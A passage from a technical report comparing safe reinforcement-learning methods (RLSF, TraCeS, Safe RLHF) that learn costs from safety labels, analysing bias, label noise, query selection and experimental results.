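However, the bound can be very loose. For example, suppose an unsafe run of 1,000 steps contains a single scrape, and a good cost model gives the scrape a 0.01 probability of being safe and every other step 0.99. The likelihood loss is close to zero, because the model correctly rates the run as unsafe. The surrogate loss is about 4,600, because it penalises the model for rating each of the 999 harmless steps as safe.

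The surrogate's best solution shows more clearly what the cost model learns. Suppose a state appears n_safe times in segments labelled safe and n_unsafe times in segments labelled unsafe. ("State" here includes the action taken in it.) These appearances contribute the following to the loss:

−n_safe × log p − n_unsafe × log(1 − p)

The minimum lies where n_safe / p = n_unsafe / (1 − p), which gives:

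p = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

So the best estimate of p is the share of the state's appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF gives the state a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a dangerous state never appears in a safe segment, so its p is 0 and its cost is 1. A harmless state can appear in both safe and unsafe segments. If it appears in 30 safe segments and 40 unsafe ones, its p is 30/70, or about 0.43, and RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1.

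### Harmless steps in unsafe runs

With correct labels, all of RLSF's errors are of this kind. A harmless state gets a cost when more than half of the segments that contain it also contain something unsafe, which is more likely with longer segments. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, just over half of the 70-step segments around a harmless step will contain an unsafe one, as will nearly all 1,000-step segments.

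Safe states close to unsafe ones are the most likely to be mislabelled. In Biased Pendulum, one of the test tasks, a cart balances a pole. The cart earns the full reward at any position up to −0.01, but every position up to −0.015 is unsafe, so the best safe place is the strip 0.005 wide between those two positions. Early in training, many runs that reach this strip probably continue into the unsafe zone, and the cost model may then treat the strip as unsafe too.

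Asking only about safety therefore doesn't fully protect a learner from confusing danger with poor performance. A beginner is often clumsy and dangerous in the same run, so harmless but clumsy movements will appear mostly in unsafe segments. The confusion can also penalise good driving. If seven in ten fast drives end in a scrape, RLSF will give a cost to driving fast on a clear road. The evaluator has made no mistake in either case. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, which spreads a single label over earlier steps in a different way, acknowledges a similar limitation: its costs reflect statistical associations and can't identify which actions caused the harm.

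Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with shorter segments or more data. Shorter segments do help, but more data helps only if it lowers the share of unsafe segments among those that contain a harmless state. If 57% of those segments really are unsafe, more runs of the same kind will give about the same figure. The share should fall as the agent becomes safer and produces more safe segments.

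But the agent may never produce the segments that would show a particular state to be safe. If the cost model overestimates the danger of a state, the agent avoids it and collects no evidence to correct the mistake. The evaluator can correct underestimates because the agent still visits those states. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop helped make policies too cautious when the software kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth. They suggest that the cost model also forgot what it had learned from older feedback.

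### The cut-off of one half

Research on multiple-instance learning suggests that the fixed cut-off is part of the problem. RLSF's labelling rule fits that framework, with segments as bags and unsafe steps as positive items. In *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, Blum and Kalai reduced learning from such bags to ordinary learning with random label errors in one direction. Their result requires the items in each bag to be independent, as *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) points out.

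If steps were independent, the same share of each harmless state's appearances, perhaps 30%, would be in safe segments, while dangerous states would never appear in them. A cut-off of 0.5 would then give every state a cost, but a cut-off of 0.15 would separate the two groups perfectly.

The steps of a run are not independent, so some safe states appear in safe segments more often than others. Even so, if the labels are correct, a single safe segment is enough to show that every state in it is safe. Chirra and colleagues assume in their conference slides that each safe state is labelled "safe" at least once. But RLSF's cut-off assigns a cost to a safe state unless it gets that label at least half the time.

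### What the safety guarantee needs

For a policy π, let B(π) be the average number of times per run that it passes through a harmless state to which RLSF has given a cost. Leaving out any discount for later steps:

estimated cost = true cost + B(π)

B(π) can't be negative, so the estimate is never too low. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that respects the limit on estimated cost also respects it on true cost. The proof depends on several conditions:

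- The evaluator labels every segment correctly.
- The labelled data contain every state and action that the policy might reach. Otherwise n_safe and n_unsafe are both zero and p has no value.
- The cost model reproduces the proportions exactly.
- The danger of a step depends only on the current state and action. A robot arm that may hold a hot pan for a second but not for a minute breaks this condition unless the state records how long it has held the pan.

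A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite data set can contain every state. The network has to generalise, and it may classify a new kind of dangerous state as safe because it resembles familiar, harmless ones. The proof gives a reason to expect most errors to be on the cautious side, but it can't guarantee that a trained robot is safe.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The guarantee can survive some labelling errors. It fails only if a dangerous state appears mostly in segments that the evaluator has called safe.

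Suppose the evaluator flips every label with the same probability e, and e is below one half. Every segment that contains a dangerous state is truly unsafe, so the share labelled "safe" is e. This is below the 50% cut-off, so the state keeps its cost of 1. A harmless state also stays on the same side of the cut-off, because the flips move its share of "safe" labels towards 50% but not past it. With unlimited data, random flips therefore leave RLSF's learned costs unchanged, including the ones it wrongly gives to harmless states.

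A hazard that evaluators usually overlook is different. The table compares it with random flips.

| State | True share of safe segments | Evaluator's errors | Share labelled safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mostly in safe segments | 0.60 | 10% random flips | 0.58 | 0 |
| Harmless, mostly in unsafe segments | 0.43 | 10% random flips | 0.44 | 1 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 10% random flips | 0.10 | 1 |
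| Dangerous, easy to overlook | 0 | Missed 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the estimated cost is below the true cost, so the guarantee no longer holds. Raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't correct this, because it has no effect on a step whose estimated cost is zero.

The cut-off thus also sets the highest miss rate that RLSF can tolerate. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would remove the cost from the harmless state in the second row, but RLSF would then assign no cost to any hazard that evaluators miss more than 20% of the time.

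Longer segments provide some accidental protection. If 30% of the segments that contain the overlooked hazard also contain a danger that evaluators always notice, the share labelled safe falls from 60% to 42%, and RLSF again assigns the hazard a cost.

False alarms can't violate the guarantee, because they only add to the overestimate. But they can make the policy worse, and errors that correlate with reward may include both false alarms and misses. In the earlier example, raters called the slow clean drive unsafe 60% of the time and the fast drive that scraped a barrier unsafe 40% of the time. RLSF would round these to a cost of 1 for the slow drive and 0 for the fast one.

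Real data are also limited. If a dangerous state has appeared in only five segments and the evaluator gets 30% of labels wrong at random, there is a 16% chance that most of the five labels are "safe". With 10% of labels wrong, the chance is just under 1%.

Chirra and colleagues did not test any of these cases. In all their experiments, a script computed error-free labels from the true cost function. They acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend experiments with people.

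### Choosing which runs to show

An evaluator can't watch every run. A common way to choose which runs to show is to train several cost models and pick the runs on which their predictions differ most, but training several networks takes a lot of computation. RLSF instead selects runs that contain new states, on the assumption that the cost model is most likely to be wrong there. Chirra and colleagues confirmed that their cost model was less accurate on such runs.

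Two continuous states are almost never equal, so RLSF needs a rule for when to treat them as the same. It multiplies the numbers that describe a state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the sign of each result. These signs form a code, and similar states tend to get the same code. A state is novel if its code has never appeared in a labelled run. The evaluator sees every run that contains at least a set number of novel states, so the number of queries falls as the agent stops reaching novel states.

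The researchers compared novelty-based querying with four alternatives. Two chose runs at random, and two chose the runs for which the cost model's predictions were least certain. In each pair, one method queried the same number of runs in every round and the other queried fewer as training went on. The alternatives had a budget of 2,000 queries, and novelty-based querying used about 1,950 on average. Novelty-based querying beat all four. Among the alternatives, choosing uncertain runs worked better than choosing at random, and reducing the number of queries over time worked better than keeping it constant. The results are averages of only three training runs.

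The code describes only the state, because including actions made the results worse. A dangerous swerve on a familiar stretch of road would therefore not count as novel, even though the cost model needs labels for actions as well as states.

Novelty-based querying also conflicts with the argument about random flips, which depends on each state getting many labels. If an evaluator overlooks a hazard, they will see another run through the same states only if it also contains enough new states. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because their labels had no errors. A noisy evaluator would probably need to see some familiar runs again.

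Someone also has to be available to answer questions throughout training. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference* removes that requirement by learning from a fixed set of labelled runs.

### RLSF against the oracle

The main experiments compared RLSF with an oracle that used a standard Lagrangian method, PPO-Lagrangian, with the true cost function. RLSF earned at least about 80% of the oracle's return on seven of the 11 benchmark tasks. This comparison somewhat disadvantages RLSF because it sets the average of six RLSF training runs against the oracle's best run. RLSF also balanced return and safety better than SIM and SDM, which received a label for every run.

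The table shows Walker2d, which has labels for whole runs, and the four tasks with a label for every step. For Walker2d, "harm" is the percentage of steps that broke the speed limit. For the others, it is the total cost, with the cost limit in brackets.

| Task | Oracle return | Oracle harm | RLSF return | RLSF harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (40) | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
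| Car Goal (40) | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (35) | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |
| Car Push (35) | 3.1 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 27.7 |

On Car Goal, RLSF slightly exceeded the limit, but so did the oracle, so the cost model may not be to blame.

In the Goal and Push tasks, an agent must avoid small obstacles while reaching a target or pushing a block to it. Contact with an obstacle lasts only a few steps. When the researchers tried longer segments on Point Goal, the cost model overestimated the danger much more and performance fell sharply.

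Three further tests, in a driving simulator called Driver, involved a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic. They also used a label for every step, because the untrained agent drove so dangerously that an evaluator would have had to label every long segment unsafe, leaving no safe examples. RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and it broke the safety rules far less often than an agent trained on reward alone, even though the reward included a penalty of 100 for a collision.

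When every step has its own label, there is no label to copy and the surrogate loss introduces no bias. Seven of the 14 tasks are labelled this way, so they don't test RLSF's central idea. The low returns on the Push tasks must have a cause other than this bias, such as ordinary prediction errors or the comparison with the oracle's best run.

The central idea did well on the seven tasks with labels for whole runs, reaching about 80% of the oracle's return on five of them. But in all seven, a step is unsafe if the agent has crossed a fixed line or exceeded a fixed speed. A cost model can learn such a rule much more easily than one that depends on the positions and speeds of several cars.

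Labelling every step takes far more work than labelling whole runs. On the tasks with labels for whole runs, the evaluator judged between about 650 and 4,200 runs. On Point Goal, the script labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps. People took 1.7 seconds to label a step in the Car Racing experiment described earlier, so at that speed Point Goal would take about 3,700 hours. A person could work faster by marking only the start and end of each contact in a video, but watching 7,900 runs would still be a lot of work for one simple task.

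*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a later paper, also attributes RLSF's caution on navigation tasks, where both its return and its cost are low, to a probable overestimate of cost.

### Using the costs for another robot

Unlike SIM and trajectory classification, RLSF produces a cost model that engineers can reuse. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with a simple agent called Point, then used that model, without further feedback, to train a four-legged robot called Doggo on the same task. The model's inputs included the positions of boundaries and obstacles but not the agent's speed or acceleration, since these would differ between the two robots.

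On the Circle task, Doggo had a return of 2.00 and a violation rate of 0.18% with the transferred costs, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true costs. On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 40, it had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3 with the transferred costs, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true costs. The transferred costs made Doggo somewhat more cautious on both tasks, although the differences on Goal are small compared with the variation between training runs.

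A side benefit of hiding the agent's speed is that the cost model can't learn that slow movement is dangerous. But it also can't learn that fast movement is dangerous, so this approach wouldn't suit a task with a speed limit.

### Raising the threshold

Because RLSF tends to overestimate cost, Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant, δ, to the cost threshold. They tested this on Car Circle, where the overestimate was relatively large, and performance improved as they increased δ.

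The guarantee still holds if δ is no larger than B(π), the amount by which RLSF overestimates the policy's cost. Suppose the limit is 10 and a policy passes through an average of eight dangerous states per run, plus six harmless ones to which RLSF also assigns a cost. RLSF would reject the policy because its estimated cost is 14, although its true cost is 8. Adding δ = 4 to the threshold would allow the policy.

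But B(π) depends on the policy. Another policy might pass through 14 dangerous states and none of the wrongly costed ones. Its estimated cost is also 14, so it also meets the higher threshold, although it exceeds the true limit. If it earns more reward, training will favour it.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the overestimate in advance and that δ therefore needs tuning. An engineer could check a value of δ by having someone label individual steps in a sample of the finished policy's runs, but would have to repeat the check whenever the policy changed.

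## TraCeS: finding the steps that caused a rejection

TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) trains a network to find the steps that led to a rejection, rather than copying the rejection to every step. Unlike RLSF, it does not require a cost threshold. Low and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

As in RLSF, the reward function is known. A rater, or a script in the rater's place, labels only whether a run was still acceptable up to a given moment. Low and colleagues use driving to explain why such labels could be easier to give than a written cost function. A car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal, and how far it can reasonably go depends on the size of the pothole, the animal's movements, the car's speed and the weather. A fixed limit on time spent outside the lane would reject manoeuvres that most people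 would accept.

### Violations that cannot be undone

TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible. Once a robot has entered a forbidden region, crashed or used up its safety allowance, it can't become acceptable again later in the same run. The assumption holds whenever costs are never negative and the rater compares their running total with a fixed limit. It would not hold for a limit on average speed, because a driver could make up for a fast stretch with a slow one.

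Let Q_t be the estimated probability that a run is still acceptable after step t, with Q₀ = 1. Under the assumption, Q_t can only fall or stay the same. Each step then has a factor between 0 and 1:

f_t = Q_t / Q_{t−1}

Multiplying the factors gives the probability for the whole run, because all the intermediate terms cancel:

Q_T = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so TraCeS uses c_t = −log f_t as the cost of a step. An invented drive with a cost limit of zero shows how the numbers behave:

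| Moment | Q_t | f_t | Cost, c_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Brakes hard | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Scrapes a barrier | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.97 |
| Drives on | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

TraCeS assigns nearly all the cost to the scrape. A second scrape would add little, because the run has already failed and its label can't get any worse. TraCeS therefore penalises a policy for breaking the limit but gives it little reason to avoid further scrapes afterwards.

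### A cost that depends on what came before

If an agent may take at most 25 steps above a certain speed, a fast step is harmless after three others but breaks the limit after 25. A cost model that receives only the current state and action can't distinguish these cases.

TraCeS uses a recurrent network that reads a run one step at a time and keeps a summary of the steps so far. The summary is tiny because the network has two layers of only four units each. A second network compares the summaries before and after a step and outputs log f_t. The policy and the network that predicts future cost also receive the summary, because whether the agent should slow down depends on how much of its allowance remains. In two timed comparisons, these additions increased training time by about 4%.

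This memory would suit the robot arm that is allowed to hold a hot pan only briefly, a case that does not meet one of the conditions of RLSF's guarantee.

### Which steps get the blame

The estimator learns by minimising the likelihood loss that Chirra and colleagues replaced in RLSF, with Q_T as the probability that a run is safe. Q_T is a product of per-step factors, so it can still collapse towards zero. Low and colleagues limit this problem by keeping log f_t at or above −7, so that no single step can multiply the probability by less than about 0.0009. Most of their experiments also include labels for the early parts of each run, which probably helps because a product of 20 factors is less likely to vanish than a product of 1,000.

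Writing the loss in terms of a run's total cost, Z = c₁ + … + c_T, shows how it assigns blame:

accepted run: loss = Z

rejected run: loss = −log(1 − exp(−Z))

In an accepted run, every step's cost adds to the loss, so training pushes all the costs towards zero. In a rejected run, the loss falls as Z rises, no matter which step raises it. Once Z reaches 3, the loss is only about 0.05 and raising Z further barely lowers it, so one high-cost step is enough to account for a rejection.

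Suppose drivers brake hard in both accepted and rejected runs but scrape barriers only in rejected ones. A high cost for hard braking would worsen the fit to the accepted runs and a high cost for scraping would not, so the loss is lowest when the scrape gets the high cost. RLSF gave a cost of 1 to a harmless state that appeared in 30 safe segments and 40 unsafe ones. TraCeS's loss would be lowest with a cost of zero for that state, provided each of the 40 unsafe segments also contained something that never occurs in an accepted one.

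Slow driving gets the same protection if raters accept slow, safe runs. If they reject all of these runs, no accepted run pushes the cost of slowness down, and the loss treats slowness the same way as a scrape. The data can also be too uniform for the labels to separate two behaviours, as when hard braking occurs only right before collisions.

### Surrogate costs

Low and colleagues call the learned costs surrogates and do not claim to recover the true ones. The labels couldn't determine the true costs anyway, because doubling every cost and the limit would leave every label unchanged.

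In the paper's plots for a true limit of 25, the estimator gave runs with a true total cost below 15 a high probability of being acceptable, and the probability dropped sharply once the total passed 25. The learned cost was highest in the five steps just after the total crossed the limit, and it was low during long stretches in which the agent did nothing unsafe. Earlier unsafe steps produced smaller peaks. The estimator had mainly learned to recognise when the total crossed the limit, rather than to assign a fixed cost to each unsafe step.

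An engineer who wants a different limit therefore needs new labels, whereas with RLSF they only need to change a number. When Low and colleagues relabelled runs with a limit of 50, TraCeS's average cost was below the limit on all four tasks they tried, although on one it was 49.9.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference* derives step costs in a related way, but from differences instead of ratios. It trains a recurrent network to predict whether a safety monitor will halt the run, and each step's cost is how much the prediction rises at that step. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up exactly to the run's label. TraCeS, unlike this method, collects new labels as the agent's behaviour changes.

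### From probabilities to a budget

The engineer chooses d, the smallest acceptable share of runs that stay within the limit. Low and colleagues usually set it to 0.9. The requirement is:

average of Q_T over the policy's runs ≥ d

When raters judge one run at a time, a requirement on the share of acceptable runs matches their judgements more closely than a CMDP's limit on average cost does.

Standard algorithms need a cost for each step that they can add up, and Q_T is a product. Its logarithm is a sum, but the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Jensen's inequality supplies the link:

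log(average of Q_T) ≥ average of log Q_T

If the right-hand side is at least log d, the left-hand side must be too. Reversing the signs gives a constraint of the familiar form:

average of (c₁ + … + c_T) ≤ −log d

When d = 0.9, the budget on the right-hand side is about 0.105. A Lagrangian method can then train the policy by treating c_t as an ordinary cost and 0.105 as its threshold.

The inequality makes the constraint stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 95 of a policy's 100 runs have a Q_T of 1 and the other five have a Q_T of 0.01. The average Q_T is 0.95, which meets the requirement. But each of the five bad runs has a cost of 4.6, so the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. The budget allows only about two such runs in 100, while the original requirement allows ten.

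Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality is at most the variance of Q_T divided by 2ε², where ε is the smallest value Q_T can take. The bound can be very loose. In the example, the gap is 0.18 and the bound is about 233.

Discounting works in the opposite direction. In their formulation, Low and colleagues give each step 1% less weight than the one before, so a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. A policy could then meet the discounted budget without meeting the original requirement.

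In tests on four tasks, the value of d mattered little near the top of its range. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit, the average true cost was 18.0 when d was 0.99 or 0.9. It rose to 26.7 at 0.8 and 49.1 at 0.5.

### Results on 12 tasks

The main experiments cover 12 simulated tasks, all with a true cost limit of 25 that TraCeS had to infer from labels. In four tasks, robots run for 1,000 steps and incur a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the speed limit is half the top speed an agent reaches when trained on reward alone. Four Circle tasks last 500 steps, and in these *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) assigns a cost for crossing a boundary wall. In four shorter Run tasks, robots run along an avenue between safety boundaries.

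In the speed tasks, dangerous runs have high reward, because running faster both earns more reward and breaks the speed limit. Slow runs are always safe, and the script always labels them as safe. These tasks therefore don't show what TraCeS would learn from a rater who mistakes poor performance for danger.

Averaged over eight training runs, TraCeS's cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks. The cost of an oracle that used PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and limit exceeded 25 on five of them. TraCeS earned at least 79% of the oracle's reward on every task, and more than the oracle on Hopper.

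Low and colleagues also built a simpler method that is likewise given neither the cost nor the limit. It predicts a cost for each step from the current state and action, subtracts the total from a learned limit, and passes the result through a sigmoid. This is the formula for a yes-or-no safety label from the start of the report, except that the limit is also unknown. The method's average cost exceeded 25 on seven of the 12 tasks and was 284 on Hopper. Adding the same constant to the learned limit and to a run's total cost leaves the prediction unchanged, and Low and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity contributed to the erratic results.

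RLSF's software supports only eight of the tasks. The table shows average reward, average cost and the number of runs labelled during training.

| Task | RLSF reward | RLSF cost | RLSF runs labelled | TraCeS reward | TraCeS cost | TraCeS runs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 3,244 | 43.2 | 16.2 | 5,830 |
| Point Circle 2 | 39.9 | 2.6 | 3,422 | 41.1 | 19.8 | 5,465 |
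| Car Circle 1 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 7,479 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 4,005 |
| Car Circle 2 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 7,601 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 2,221 | 5.8 | 9,036 | 2,885 | 19.5 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,469 | 0.5 | 4,349 | 2,373 | 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,578 | 20.4 | 6,690 | 1,611 | 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks. It also needed fewer labelled runs on six tasks, and 37% fewer in total. RLSF stayed much further below the limit on five tasks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF also earned more reward, so its caution had no visible downside there.

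Low and colleagues capped TraCeS at slightly fewer labelled runs than RLSF used on the two Point Circle tasks, and at 10,000 on Walker2d. With these caps, RLSF matched or beat TraCeS on reward and had a far lower cost on all three tasks. The advantage of TraCeS on such tasks is that nobody has to specify the limit.

The comparison may also be unfair to RLSF. Chirra and colleagues designed it for labels that mean "this segment contains an unsafe step". In these experiments, the label meant that the total cost since the start of the run had passed 25. The first 25 unsafe steps of a run therefore lie in segments labelled safe, and every segment after the limit is passed is labelled unsafe, even if it is harmless. Such labels suit a method with a memory of the run much better than one that, like RLSF, classifies each step by itself.

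All these figures are average costs, but TraCeS's constraint is on the share of runs that stay within the limit. An average of 24.1 on Walker2d doesn't show whether 90% of the runs stayed below 25.

### What counts as one labelled run

The script gives a verdict at a checkpoint every 20 steps in the speed and Circle tasks and every five steps in the Run tasks. At 20-step intervals, a labelled run of 1,000 steps has 50 verdicts, and the 4,657 runs on Ant have more than 230,000 in total. The script also labelled an existing data set, which the researchers used to pre-train both RLSF's cost model and TraCeS's estimator. The counts in the table exclude those labels.

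Because violations are irreversible, a person could give all 50 verdicts by watching the run once and pressing a button at the first checkpoint where it is no longer acceptable. That answer has 51 possible values, including "never", and can carry up to 5.7 bits of information, compared with one bit for a verdict on the whole run. But a limit of 25 would be hard to apply by eye, because the rater would have to count the steps a robot had spent above a certain speed.

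Low and colleagues varied the spacing of the checkpoints, with 1,000 labelled runs each time. The table gives reward and cost.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,766 / 14.3 | 2,803 / 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086 / 21.3 | 2,131 / 28.3 | 1,990 / 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,505 / 24.5 | 1,502 / 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,657 / 22.6 | 1,398 / 29.6 | 1,380 / 28.0 |

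Performance fell most on Walker2d, where the policy lost reward and exceeded the limit at both wider checkpoint spacings. Low and colleagues suggest that good Walker2d policies run close to the speed limit, so small errors in assigning blame change the policy a lot. Wider spacing also leaves fewer pairs of neighbouring verdicts with one before a violation and one after it, and these pairs narrow the violation down to a short stretch of the run. Ant did slightly better with fewer checkpoints, which suggests its violations are easy to recognise.

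In the hardest version, each run gets only one label, at the end. With 5,000 such labels, TraCeS did as well on Ant as it had with 1,000 runs and checkpoints. HalfCheetah's average cost rose to 50.8, twice the limit, and AntRun's was 26.6. On CarRun the cost was only 6.2, but the reward fell by about a tenth. This version uses a tenth as many labels as 1,000 long runs with checkpoints, but someone would have to watch five times as many runs.

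TraCeS stayed below the limit on all four tasks in that test even when its estimator started as a random network, so training the estimator beforehand was optional.

### Choosing runs with 1,000 to spend

The checkpoint experiment is one of a set of tests that used only 1,000 labelled runs per training run. TraCeS's average cost was again below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the simpler method's average cost was above 25 on ten. Reward was 25% lower than in the main experiment on Walker2d and 13% lower on Ant.

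Some policies failed, which the averages don't show. On Point Circle 2, the average cost over eight training runs was 22.1, with a standard deviation of 17.7. Costs can't be negative, so with a spread that wide, at least one of the eight policies must have had a cost above 25. The same is true of Point Circle 1 and Car Circle 2.

To choose which runs to label, TraCeS doesn't need to train several networks. Its estimator outputs a probability distribution for the cost of each step, with a mean and a variance. For a given run, the variances add up, and the software computes the coefficient of variation:

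CV = √(sum of the variances) / sum of the means

The rater receives the runs with the highest coefficient of variation (CV). A run with an expected total cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a CV of 1. A run with an expected cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CV of only 0.2, although its cost is more uncertain in absolute terms. The rule therefore favours runs that look nearly safe but might not be, and the rater gets few questions about obvious violations.

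Selection by CV earned more reward than a random choice of 1,000 runs on ten of the 12 tasks, mostly by small margins. The clearest benefit was in average cost on two tasks, which was 18.0 with CV and 31.1 with random selection on Hopper, and 24.3 and 30.8 on BallRun. Random selection had the lower cost on five other tasks.

Unlike RLSF, which uses a novelty rule, TraCeS can select familiar behaviour for labelling again as long as the estimator's predictions for it remain uncertain. The experiments did not measure whether contradictory labels keep those predictions uncertain enough for the behaviour to be selected again.

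### The flip experiment

Low and colleagues also tested random errors by flipping each checkpoint label with a fixed probability, in both the initial training data and the labels collected later. They again used 1,000 labelled runs. The table gives reward and cost.

| Task | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,607 / 15.9 | 2,293 / 24.4 | 2,346 / 17.2 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,344 / 33.9 | 1,373 / 27.3 | 1,310 / 49.0 |
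| AntRun | 494 / 23.0 | 468 / 21.0 | 364 / 18.8 | 310 / 25.8 |
| CarRun | 566 / 21.4 | 544 / 17.8 | 532 / 11.7 | 457 / 27.4 |

The TraCeS paper concludes that the method is robust to moderate noise, with costs near or below the limit when up to 10% of labels are flipped. Results on three of the tasks support this, but on Hopper the average cost was 36% over the limit with only 5% of labels flipped, and nearly twice the limit with 20% flipped. On AntRun, cost mostly stayed close to or below the limit, but reward fell by 37%.

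Hopper's results vary so much between training runs that none of its three averages with flips is statistically clearly above 25. This variation is itself a problem, because an engineer who trains one policy could get one much worse than the average. The standard deviation rose from 4.7 without flips to 55.2 with 20% flips.

Low and colleagues argue that noise makes TraCeS more conservative. Noisy labels make the predicted probabilities vary more from run to run, which widens the gap in Jensen's inequality and tightens the constraint. This fits the results for AntRun and CarRun at 10% noise, where both cost and reward fell, but it can't explain why Hopper's cost went up.

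An idealised calculation points to another effect. It assumes that the estimator has unlimited data and reproduces the share of "acceptable" labels exactly. With a flip rate e, the flip formula gives a surely safe run a Q_T of 1 − e and a surely unsafe run a Q_T of e. The budget is 0.105 throughout.

| Flip rate | Cost of a surely safe run | Cost of a surely unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 3.00 |
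| 10% | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 1.61 |

At 5%, a perfectly safe policy uses half of its budget. At 10% it uses all of it, and at 20% its cost is more than twice the budget, so no policy can meet the constraint.

A run can't reach a cost of 25 within its first 20 steps, so every correct label at the first checkpoint is "acceptable". If a fifth of those labels are flipped, the ideal estimator assigns a cost of 0.223 to the opening steps of every run, and the agent can't avoid it by behaving better. The Lagrange multiplier then keeps rising and reward counts for less and less, which would fit the falling rewards on AntRun and CarRun.

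It would not explain Hopper, where a rising multiplier should have reduced the cost. A large multiplier also magnifies errors in the estimated costs, so the policy may have been responding to noise, but that is a guess. At 5%, the budget is still large enough for a safe policy, but Hopper already exceeded the limit.

An engineer who knew the flip rate could correct for the charge by lowering d. For a 20% flip rate, the flip formula lowers d from 0.9 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74, which raises the budget to 0.30. However, engineers rarely know the flip rate.

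### Errors that real raters would make

Flipping checkpoint labels independently is a fairly mild kind of noise. A sequence such as "acceptable, rejected, acceptable, acceptable" is impossible when violations are irreversible, so comparing neighbouring labels reveals many of the errors. A person who wrongly decides at step 300 that a robot has committed a violation would reject every later checkpoint, and those 35 or so wrong labels would be consistent with each other.

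*Redistribution-based Cost Inference* tests errors of this larger kind in simulated highway driving, flipping the verdict on a random 20% of whole runs in one test and moving the moment of the halt by up to 15 steps in another. Its method's violation rate rose less than those of two simpler methods tested alongside it, neither of which was TraCeS.

Errors correlated with the reward would affect TraCeS much as they affect RLSF. With the earlier rejection rates of 60% for the slow clean drive and 40% for the fast drive with the scrape, the ideal estimator would assign them costs of 0.92 and 0.51. Both are over the budget, but the drive with the scrape has the lower cost as well as the higher reward.

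Raters' standards may also change during training. Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS assumes a reasonably consistent labelling rule, and that some recalibration might be needed if raters become stricter.

### The human study

In one experiment, a person judged the robot's behaviour instead of a script. The task was to keep HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, from falling over for 150 steps. For each training run, the annotator watched 100 attempts and marked those in which the robot fell. After training, the annotator judged ten test attempts by each policy without knowing which method had produced it.

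Each method had three training runs and 30 test runs in total. The robot stayed upright in 20 test runs (66.7%) with TraCeS, 15 (50.0%) with RLSF and 10 (33.3%) with the simpler method. If TraCeS and RLSF were equally good, a difference of at least five runs would still arise by chance about one time in five. That estimate treats the test runs as independent, but runs of the same policy resemble each other, so the evidence for a difference is even weaker. TraCeS's lead over the simpler method is larger, but that method's results also varied most between training runs.

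The researchers switched off the reward so that the policy would learn from the labels alone, so the robot gained nothing by moving fast, and standing still for 150 steps counted as a complete success. Falls are easy to see, and the annotator never had to judge a run that was safe but slow or clumsy. The study shows that TraCeS can learn from 100 human verdicts about an obvious failure, but it does not test whether the method can distinguish danger from poor performance.

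## Safe RLHF: separate harm labels for language models

People who rate chatbots see safe but poor behaviour all the time, because a language model can avoid most harm by refusing to answer.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Each response corresponds to a trajectory in a control task. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the single preference with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and used a Lagrangian method to balance the two. They describe this as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar later adapted Safe RLHF to control tasks to compare it with PreSa.

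### Refusing as slow, clean driving

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks. The other follows the instruction more fully and is better structured, so it is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked.

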